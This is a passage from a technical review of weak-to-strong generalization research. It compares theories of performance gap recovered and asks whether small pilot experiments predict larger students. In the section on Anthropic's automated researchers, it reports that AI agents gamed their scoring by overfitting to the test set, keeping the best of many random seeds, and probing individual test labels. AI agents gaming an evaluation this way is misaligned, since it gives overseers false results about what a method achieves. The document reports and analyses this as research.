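The two largest models need far fewer dimensions than the rest, but Electra was also pretrained differently from the BERT models. Image models do not follow the same pattern. For estimating age from photographs of faces, the dimension was 194 for ResNet-18 and 589 for the much larger ResNet-152. That measurement counts the directions that hold 99% of the variation in a model's features, whether or not the task needs them, so it is less relevant to the theory.

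#### Measuring the overlap

In the face experiment, one student learned from five ResNet teachers, and PGR tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller share of the teacher's dimension. However, the student and teacher describe an image with different lists of features, and the paper matches these lists using a random matrix, which scrambles any real correspondence between them. All five reported overlaps are within 0.2% of the value expected for unrelated feature spaces, so they provide no evidence about which features the models share. The expected value is the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the length of the shorter list. For ResNet-18 this is 443 × 194 / 512, or 167.9, and the paper reports 167.6.

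The role of variance has better support. When the researchers added noise to the training labels, PGR rose in the face, image-classification and sentiment experiments, as expected if the gain comes from averaging out noise. In a simulation where label noise was no larger than the errors due to the features, the student could fail to beat its teacher. The paper suggests that the effect of dimension may reverse in such cases, because a student that fits the truth better usually needs more dimensions.

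### Which errors the student reproduces

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoid the matching problem by looking at how each model's features relate the same examples to one another. This lets them compare two models even if their features have nothing in common. Their theory uses the features of both models to predict R, the error that the student inherits from its teacher.

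A model's principal representation is the part of its features that a training sample captures reliably. Only what a model learns through this part affects its answers on new examples. Let P_w be an operation that keeps the patterns the teacher can express through its principal representation and removes the others, and let P_s do the same for the student. Xue and colleagues prove that, up to an error that vanishes with more data, the mean squared difference between the student and its ceiling model is

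‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

where y is the list of correct answers and n is now the number of weakly labelled examples. The factor I − P_w leaves the part of the truth that the teacher could not learn, and P_s then keeps whatever the student could have expressed. The student thus falls short of its ceiling by exactly the knowledge that its own features could express and the teacher's could not. In well-behaved cases this difference equals R, so dividing it by the gap between teacher and ceiling gives 1 − PGR.

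#### Harmless overfitting

In the paper's simplest example, the student has a feature that equals the correct answer y, while the teacher's main feature mixes y with noise. The teacher's best prediction is 0.6y plus noise with a variance of 0.24. Its error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40, where the 0.4² comes from predicting only 60% of y.

The student also has a very large number of random features, which it uses to fit the weak labels almost perfectly, including their noise. On new examples these features contribute almost nothing, and the student predicts 0.6y. Its error is 0.16, the square of the teacher's, which gives a PGR of 0.60. Medvedev and colleagues found the same squaring in linear random feature networks, but their student had to stop training early. A student that reproduces its training labels may therefore still avoid the same kind of error on new examples, if only its unreliable features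 can express that error.

#### Predictions for real models

Computing the formula requires correct answers, but computing the overall size of P_s(I − P_w) does not. Xue and colleagues tested whether this size predicts the student's error in three experiments, each with one student and many teachers. In the first, MolBERT learned from 150 small transformers. In the second, a large embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, learned two ethics tasks from 22 other embedding models. In the third, Qwen-7B learned science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension from 28 smaller language models, with full fine-tuning.

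The correlation was strong in all three, even though full fine-tuning falls outside the theory. The measure also reflected differences that teacher size did not. Some of the smaller molecular teachers produced better students than larger ones, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining. Among the smaller teachers of Qwen-7B, the measure still predicted the student's error well, but teacher size did not.

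These results are the best evidence from real language models for any of the theories. But part of the correlation may reflect that accurate teachers produce accurate students. Comparing the measure with each teacher's own error would show how much the measure adds. The experiments also use the same student throughout each task, so they do not test what the theory implies about student size. If a larger student can express more of what its teacher missed, P_s(I − P_w) grows, and PGR rises only if the ceiling improves faster.

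#### Correct neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the similarity between examples to explain how a student can correct its teacher's errors. Their main condition, called expansion, is roughly that examples the teacher labels wrongly have many neighbours that it labels correctly. If the student tends to give similar examples the same answer, the correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh a wrong label. Their theory also covers examples that the teacher did not label, and they run experiments to check whether expansion holds in practice.

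Pretraining could help by giving examples with the same answer more similar representations in the student. Larger students might then correct more of the teacher's errors, but only those scattered among correct labels. If the teacher gets a whole group of similar questions wrong, the labels on neighbouring questions support the wrong answer. Xue and colleagues point out that the theory attributes all correction to the student not fitting the wrong labels, so it leaves out harmless overfitting, in which a student fits wrong labels but still generalizes well.

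### Features that change during fine-tuning

Most of these proofs assume that the student's features stay fixed, but Burns and colleagues got better results from full fine-tuning, which changes the features. In two theories that allow this change, pretraining supplies knowledge that the teacher lacks.

#### Easy skills from the teacher

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) begins with ridge regression on fixed features. When teacher and student have the same features, the student can beat the teacher only by correcting for regularization that is below the optimal level. A student with a pretrained direction that correlates with the true one can beat even an optimally regularized teacher. This benefit grows with the square of the correlation, which resembles the warm start in Yao and colleagues' theorem. The ceiling model would benefit from the same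 direction, so the result does not determine whether PGR rises.

In the nonlinear part of the paper, the task combines an easy skill with a hard one. Moniri and Hassani give the example of conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes both vocabulary and logical reasoning. Vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language, while reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy skill, while the student already has the hard one from pretraining. They prove that one training step on weak labels teaches the student the easy skill without erasing the hard one, although further training could erase it.

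Only simulations support these results. A student of this kind also starts with something its teacher never learned, so some of its PGR would come from that head start, as it did for the 14B mathematics student.

#### The 2026 feature-elicitation theory

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, follow the student through many training steps and assume less about what it knows. In their setting, a reward model scores an input x, and the true score is a sum over several tasks:

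r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Each task k depends on the input only through one direction, θ_k, and the student has a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining gives the student a subspace that contains θ_k, but not θ_k itself. If the input has 1,024 dimensions and the subspace has 128, the student has to search only those 128 for θ_k. Yao and colleagues' student instead starts near one particular direction.

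The teacher is a small network that has already learned one of the tasks almost perfectly. The student generates inputs, nearly all of them inside that task's subspace, and the teacher scores them. The student then trains on a nonlinear transformation of the scores, which strengthens the signal about the direction.

The main theorem concerns a subspace of s dimensions. After roughly s^1.5 training steps, a constant fraction of the student's neurons for the task have an alignment with θ of at least 1 − e. Up to logarithmic factors, the error e can be no smaller than the largest of three quantities: the teacher's error in its scores, the misalignment of the teacher's neurons, and the share of inputs from outside the subspace. The proof requires each of these to be at most about 1/√s. It also requires the task function to be symmetric around zero and have no quadratic trend, which makes the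 direction hard to find without help.

For a subspace of s = 128 dimensions, s^1.5 is about 1,450 and 1/√s is about 0.09. If the function is a fourth-degree polynomial, a teacher learning the same task from ordinary labels would need on the order of 100 million examples. These figures omit constants. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, the student's neurons that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95.

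Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its skills on other tasks if those tasks have enough neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can destroy skills on tasks that resemble the target task. In the simulation, neurons for another task drifted to an alignment of 0.8 with the target direction. The two procedures also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, so this does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

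The theorem is more about elicitation than about beating the teacher. The student finds a direction that pretraining had only narrowed down, but its remaining error on the task has a lower bound that includes the teacher's error. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its teacher because it learns the task and also keeps skills the teacher never had. They analyse only the network's first layer, not its output scores, so PGR cannot be calculated from their analysis.

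Making the student wider changes nothing in the theorem if every group of neurons grows in proportion. Better pretraining would matter by reducing s, the dimension of the subspace. Reducing s from 128 to 32 cuts the number of steps by a factor of eight and raises the tolerated teacher error from 0.09 to 0.18. A student with more precise knowledge could thus succeed with fewer labels or a worse teacher. If larger models had narrower subspaces, this effect might look like PGR growing with model size, but no measurement of real models establishes that they do.

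### Predictions about size and the decline on chess

The table lists what each theory assumes and what it implies when the student grows and the teacher stays fixed. Where a paper derives no trend in PGR, the entry gives the condition under which one would appear.

| Theory | Main assumptions | PGR as the student grows | Test on real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Fixed features that can express the truth; convexity; squared error | Rises only if the gap to the ceiling grows faster than the reproduced error | Molecules, essays and reviews; one student per task |
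| *Discrepancies are Virtue* | Good features in both models; errors mostly from noisy labels | Rises if overlap shrinks enough; can fall if only the student's dimension shrinks | Images and movie reviews; one student per task |
| Xue and colleagues | Fixed features, of which a reliable part determines new answers | Depends on how much the student can express that its teacher missed | Molecules and language tasks; one student per experiment |
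| Lang and colleagues | Wrong labels have many correct neighbours; similar examples get similar answers | May rise if larger students group examples better | Checks of the expansion condition |
| Moniri and Hassani | Pretrained direction or hard skill that the teacher lacks | May rise with better features; falls if training erases more skill | None; simulations only |
| Awano and Suzuki | Known subspace; very accurate teacher; inputs concentrated on the task | No trend from width alone | None; simulations only |

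On OpenAI's chess puzzles, PGR fell as students grew, and with the smallest teachers, student accuracy hardly changed. The basic form of the misfit inequality cannot explain this. It assumes that every student can represent the true function, in which case more disagreement with the teacher would mean a higher PGR. Larger chess students disagreed more with their teachers, so their PGR should have been higher.

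The exact formula for linear heads does allow a decline when smaller students cannot fully express the correct answers. Suppose playing well has an easy, a medium and a hard part, which account for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the variation in correct answers. The teacher captures only the easy part and adds noise of 0.1 that no student can express, so its error is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

| What the student's features can express | Ceiling model's error | Student's error | PGR |
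|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy part only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Easy and medium parts, separately | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three parts, separately | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| All three parts, as a single feature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

In the first three rows, the student's accuracy stays flat while its ceiling rises. The teacher's labels carry no information about the medium and hard parts, so features for those parts help only the ceiling model. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the student also falls short of its ceiling by exactly what it can express and its teacher cannot.

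The last student has the same ceiling as the one above it but a much higher PGR. Its single feature combines all three parts, so labels that reflect only the easy part also improve its answers on the rest. This may explain the difference between OpenAI's settings. A large language model may have one prominent feature for whether an answer is correct, which applies to both easy and hard questions, while a stronger chess model may add separate features for deeper tactics. To test this, researchers could train linear heads on frozen chess and language students of several sizes and measure how much of the teacher's error each head reproduces.

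Moniri and Hassani's theory is consistent with the results for the chess students that solved fewer puzzles after weak supervision than before it, because long training on weak labels could erase a hard skill learned in pretraining. The theory of correct neighbours is also consistent with these results if a weak player's mistakes cluster in hard positions whose neighbours it also gets wrong.

The two remaining theories fit chess less well. *Discrepancies are Virtue* assumes a teacher whose features are good enough for the task, and Awano and Suzuki assume a teacher that has nearly mastered it. A small chess model with a low puzzle score probably meets neither condition.

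## What small pilots have shown about larger students

Since no theory predicts how PGR changes with student size, researchers have to test new training methods on students within their budget. The results of several methods have changed with student size. Some were useless or slightly harmful in small students but worked well in large ones, while others helped only small students.

### The confidence loss

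OpenAI's most successful method on language tasks would have looked like a failure in a small pilot. The method, called the confidence loss, adds a term to ordinary training that strengthens the student's own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. Burns and colleagues define it as

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability for one of the two answers, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and f̂(x) is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch became 1, which suits tasks with two equally common answers. They raised the weight α from zero to its final value over the first 20% of training.

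The two terms amount to training on a single target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x). Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the student rejects it, so f̂(x) is 0. The target is 0.9 in ordinary training, 0.45 when α is 0.5, which is nearly neutral, and about 0.23 when α is 0.75, which is clearly closer to the student's prediction.

Whether strengthening the student's answers helps should depend on how often the student is right when it disagrees with the teacher. If the teacher has 60% accuracy, the student has 61%, and they disagree on 21% of questions, then the disagreements where the student is right make up 11% of all questions and those where it is wrong make up 10%. Strengthening its answers would then do about as much harm as good. A student with 75% accuracy that disagrees with the same teacher on 25% of questions could gain much more, because it is right on 20%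 of all questions and wrong on only 5% when they disagree.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary training. When the smallest teacher supervised the largest student, the loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets the loss helped little or hurt performance, for example where teacher and student were close in size. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

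Burns and colleagues set the final α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the largest students received a stronger version of the method. Some of the jump may therefore come from α rather than student size. Running both values at every size would show how much.

#### EleutherAI's test with an 8B student

In 2024, EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with a 0.5B Qwen1.5 teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, using an α of 0.5. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not significant in either a paired t-test (p = .135) or a signed-rank test (p = .079).

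Despite the discouraging results of these tests, the confidence loss probably helped slightly on most of the datasets and hurt by a larger amount on a few. If it had no real effect, it would come out ahead by chance on 16 or more of the 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests EleutherAI used also take the size of each difference into account, so the drops on the other five datasets must have been larger than the typical gain.

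The pilot could not have detected the large effect that OpenAI found, which appeared in much larger students. EleutherAI marked the approximate position of its two models on OpenAI's chart, and in that region the curves with and without the confidence loss nearly coincide. By EleutherAI's approximation, its student had about 250 times as much pretraining compute as its teacher, whereas OpenAI's largest student had about ten million times as much as the smallest teacher. We would expect a small, uncertain gain at 8B whether or not the loss becomes powerful in larger students.

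EleutherAI also tried penalising uncertain predictions, training only on examples where the student was unsure, and using a trained student to relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself. None of these reliably beat ordinary training. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models. OpenAI's results support this warning, since ordinary training recovered only about a quarter of the gap when the smallest teacher trained the largest student.

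Other small tests disagree about whether the confidence loss helps or hurts. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight gain in GPT-2 models with α set to only 0.2. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the teacher on one kind of data and had it label another. With students of 7B to 8B parameters, the confidence loss lowered PGR from 0.109 to 0.005 in one comparison and from 0.304 to 0.176 in another. A teacher makes different errors on unfamiliar data, so these drops may have little to do with size.

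### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Bootstrapping replaces one large step from teacher to student with several smaller ones. The teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, that model labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, which made three rounds of training. PGR improved, especially for larger students. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as the gap between teacher and student grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising.

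Training in small steps, where each trained student teaches the next, can recover more of the gap than training the last student directly. Suppose the original teacher solves 20% of puzzles, the next three models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%, and each student recovers 40% of the gap between its own teacher and its ceiling. The three students then reach 26%, 36% and 47%, and the last has recovered 61% of the gap between the original teacher and its own ceiling. If direct training by the original teacher recovers only 10% of that gap, the same student reaches 24.5%.

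In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because wide gaps between teacher and student did not reduce PGR in those settings. But small steps should help somewhat even when PGR is the same at every distance. Suppose the first teacher's accuracy is 60%, three successively larger students have ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75%, and each student recovers 10% of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling. The chain then reaches 62.8%, while training the largest student directly on the first teacher's labels reaches 61.5%. Either the researchers could not detect a difference this small, or the gains did not add up, perhaps because each student passed on errors it had copied.

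Each round of bootstrapping in chess also used 50,000 new puzzles, so the whole chain used three times as much data as direct training, although the final student trained on only 50,000 puzzles.

*Trust Functions* reports a newer test on chess, with a chain of Qwen3 models that starts from a 0.6B teacher. With ordinary weak labels, the chain raised the 14B student's accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1%. With a filter that kept only the most trustworthy labels, it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 48.2%. The filtered chain added 1.5 points for the 4B student, 2.1 for the 8B and 4.1 for the 14B. But larger students also came later in the chain, so this growth could reflect the number of steps as much as student size.

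Elsewhere the results are modest. Jeon and colleagues found bootstrapping about equal to ordinary training. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini somewhat reduced the final model's loss of accuracy, but the loss was still too large. A pilot whose teacher and student are close in size leaves little room for intermediate models, and would probably have shown no benefit even in chess.

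### Methods whose effect changes sign

*Trust Functions* also reports two experiments, each with a method that helped some students and harmed others. In the first column below, an existing reward model selected which weak labels to use in training on general-knowledge questions. In the second, the researchers gave the student easier chess puzzles without making the labels more accurate. The figures are percentage points gained or lost compared with training on randomly selected weak labels.

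| Student | Reward-model filter, general knowledge | Easier puzzles, chess |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo2-1B | −2.9 | – |
| OLMo2-7B | −0.5 | – |
| OLMo2-13B | +3.7 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.2 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.3 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.1 | −2.2 |

A pilot with OLMo2-1B would have led researchers to reject the reward-model filter, although it clearly helped the 13B student. The filter also did best in the largest Qwen3 model, but there it only stopped being harmful. A pilot with the 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models would have favored easier puzzles, which then lowered the accuracy of the two larger students. Differences of about a point could be chance, but the filter's effect improved with student size while that of easier puzzles worsened, so no general correction would turn a small student's result into a large student's.

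### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best-known small-scale success that did not carry over comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of raising PGR with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

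The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, even at this scale. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they could tune their methods to the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even without cheating, picking the best of many scored attempts favours methods that happened to do well on those questions.

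#### Transfer to other tasks

For a fairer test, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing new training settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues attribute the method's failure on coding to its heavy use of the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. The student was the same size in both tests, so size cannot explain the difference. But if a method's effect can reverse because the student knows less about a task, it could also reverse between a small student and a large one.

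#### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 in the pilot. There is no published result on a larger student for the method that scored 0.97.

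The method treats each weak label as uncertain evidence. It starts from the student's preference between two replies, estimates how reliable the teacher is on that kind of example, and combines the preference with the reliability estimate using Bayes' rule. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the process repeats twice with the improved student.

Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers reply B, while the student gives reply A a probability of 0.8. The combined probability of A is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.63, so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives A only 0.55, the result is about 0.34 and the teacher's label stands. The student's preference has to exceed 0.7 to change any answer, so when its preferences are weak, the method does almost the same thing as ordinary training.

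Wen and colleagues report that the production trial failed because Sonnet's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. The trial shows that success with a 4B student did not guarantee success in production. It cannot establish that the student's size caused the failure, because it also changed the dataset and the training system and tested only one method.

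The report predicts failures in both directions. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with the small models but might work with more capable ones.

### A case where small-scale results carried over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had more success in a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with harmful requests, in models of roughly 2B to 7B parameters. For each behaviour, they then applied one of the best methods to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement persisted in all ten cases.

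The agents in this study had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden. When they let agents optimize a single benchmark instead, the result did not generalize. A method that exploits a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to do well on the multi-benchmark test, and such quirks may account for much of what fails to transfer between models.

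The study is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training, since no weaker model supplied the labels. About three quarters of the methods used text that the target model had generated itself. The increase in model size was also small, less than a factor of five. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and open models of 32B and 72B parameters, Chen and colleagues ran new searches on those models instead of transferring methods from the small ones.

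### What a pilot can establish

A small pilot is a controlled experiment, and its results are reliable evidence about the models in it. If two methods use the same teacher, student and data, and enough repeated runs show a difference, the method caused the difference. A pilot can also expose faulty code, leaked labels and a badly chosen stopping rule before a large run begins, or show that a mechanism exists. OpenAI's experiment with linear probes on SciQ, which did not require a large model, established that equally accurate labels can produce very different students.

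König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, separate this kind of validity from external validity, which concerns whether an effect holds for the model of interest. They argue that small models alone cannot establish external validity, however many of them researchers train, so someone has to run a test at larger scale. The most severe case they describe is a behaviour that appears only above some size, because researchers cannot study it at all in smaller models.

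The confidence loss relies on answers the student already gets right, and a small student has few of them to strengthen. A pilot with a small student therefore cannot show how much the loss would affect a large student, or even whether it would help. Averaging out random label errors requires much less of the student, since even untrained random-feature models can filter out some of a teacher's noise. Pilot results about this mechanism are more likely to hold for larger students, provided that the larger student's teacher makes similar errors.

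#### Lessons from research on pretraining

Pretraining researchers have studied predictions across scale for longer, with mixed results. König and colleagues describe developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But such forecasts often concern pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with size. Forecasts of scores on particular tasks are less reliable.

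Small models can be a good guide to which training data to use for a larger model, if they are not too small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on a large model and on models up to 175 times smaller, but that models 370 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour poorly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that conclusions from small runs transferred better when the runs used very low learning rates.

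Small models are also harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that four random settings include a good one is therefore about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The researchers could not fit a reliable relationship between size and loss with 4 or 16 settings per size, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

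These studies did not use weak teachers, so their exact numbers do not apply, but the same problem could distort a pilot that tries only one combination of settings for each weak-to-strong method. A new method with several unfamiliar settings may look worse than ordinary training in a small student only because nobody found the right values.

### An extrapolation that misses a later change

Testing several small students instead of one does not remove the problem. Suppose a team measures how much a new method changes PGR in three students, each with ten times the pretraining compute of the one before. The results are −0.04, −0.03 and −0.02, which fall exactly on a straight line. The table extends the line to larger students and compares it with invented true values for a method that starts to help only when the student knows far more than its teacher.

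| Student's compute, relative to the smallest | Change in PGR from the line | True change in PGR |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 10 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.02 | +0.55 |

The line predicts a gain of 0.02 for the largest student, but the method actually raises PGR by 0.55, so the team would probably abandon a method that works. Because the line fits the data perfectly, the team would have no sign of the error. Even a test on a student with 10,000 times the compute would match the line, because the change appears only in even larger students.

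Error bars would not have helped either. If each of the three measurements has a standard error of 0.02, the prediction for the largest student has a standard error of about 0.07, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.12 to +0.16. That interval is too wide to determine the sign, but it still excludes the true value, because it accounts for noise in the measurements and not for the chance that the trend stops being a straight line.

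Lourie and colleagues met a milder version of this problem with real models. They compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. Near the sizes they had tested, one design was clearly better. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, the other design eventually overtook it if they let the lowest achievable loss differ between the two, but not if they assumed it was the same for both. They advise trusting such extrapolations mainly near the data.

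### Design checks for a pilot

#### Sizes and checkpoints

Testing a few widely spaced student sizes is more informative than testing many similar ones, as Lourie and colleagues also recommend. A pilot with students of 0.5B, 4B and 32B parameters might show a change of sign like the ones in *Trust Functions*. Each size needs its own tuning, with more attempts for the smallest. This is practical because the compute needed to fine-tune on a fixed set of labels grows roughly in proportion to the student's size, so sixteen runs with a 0.5B student take about as much compute as one with an 8B student.

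Checkpoints of a single model help show why an effect changes, because they differ in knowledge but not in size. If the confidence loss depends on knowledge, it should help late checkpoints more than early ones. Researchers could plot the method's effect against each student's accuracy without a teacher, for checkpoints and finished models together. If all the points follow one curve, knowledge of the task would predict the effect better than parameter count. If larger models lie on a separate curve, size matters in some other way.

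#### A baseline without the teacher

The OLMo2 general-knowledge results in *Trust Functions* show why a pilot should split PGR into a head start and a contribution from training. The teacher was the untrained 1B model, which had 43.1% accuracy.

| Student | Untrained | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR | Head start | Added by training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
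| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

PGR falls only slightly from the smallest student to the largest, but the contribution of the weak labels nearly disappears. The 13B student's accuracy improved by less than a point. Reporting PGR alone would suggest that weak supervision worked about equally well at every size. A stricter comparison could replace the untrained score with the score after unsupervised elicitation.

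This baseline also takes the least compute to test on models larger than the pilot's, since a team can prompt a large model without training it. Prompting accuracy rose sharply among OpenAI's largest models, where the confidence loss was also most effective. A team that saw a similar rise would have reason to doubt a straight line fitted to results from small students.

#### Different kinds of error

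How well a method works may also depend on the kind of mistakes small models make. The confidence loss, for example, recovered almost none of the gap when OpenAI wrote the teacher's answer into the prompt. Unfamiliar data can also make a method fail. Jeon and colleagues found that ordinary weak-to-strong training left the student less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of image corruption, such as blur or noise. A pilot should therefore include random errors, errors that follow an easily learned rule, and labels from a teacher working outside its training data. If the ranking of methods changes with the type of error, it is unlikely to hold for human supervisors.

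#### A large model kept for the end

Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their results against the correct labels while developing their methods, so keeping GPT-4 and most of the language datasets for the final test was an important safeguard. The final test could have contradicted the pilot, and it showed a far larger effect for the confidence loss than the small students did. The held-out model has to be much larger than the others, and the team should write down its prediction before running the test.

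Researchers can also save money by training only a linear probe on a large frozen model, instead of using a smaller student. In OpenAI's experiments, this ran much faster than full fine-tuning. A frozen large model keeps all of its pretrained knowledge, so this kind of pilot avoids the main weakness of a small student. The confidence loss and bootstrapping both showed early promise in such tests. However, the methods that work best with probes are not always the best for full fine-tuning. Two simpler losses that discourage uncertain predictions helped the probes, but in full fine-tuning they generally did less well than the confidence loss.

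In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions behind each result, testing how sensitive the result is to them, and repeating old experiments as new models appear. The confidence loss experiment is an obvious one to repeat. Chen and colleagues have already trained an open model with 72B parameters. By EleutherAI's approximation, a student of that size has about 80 times the pretraining compute of the 8B student in the 2024 test, but less than 1/700 of GPT-4's.
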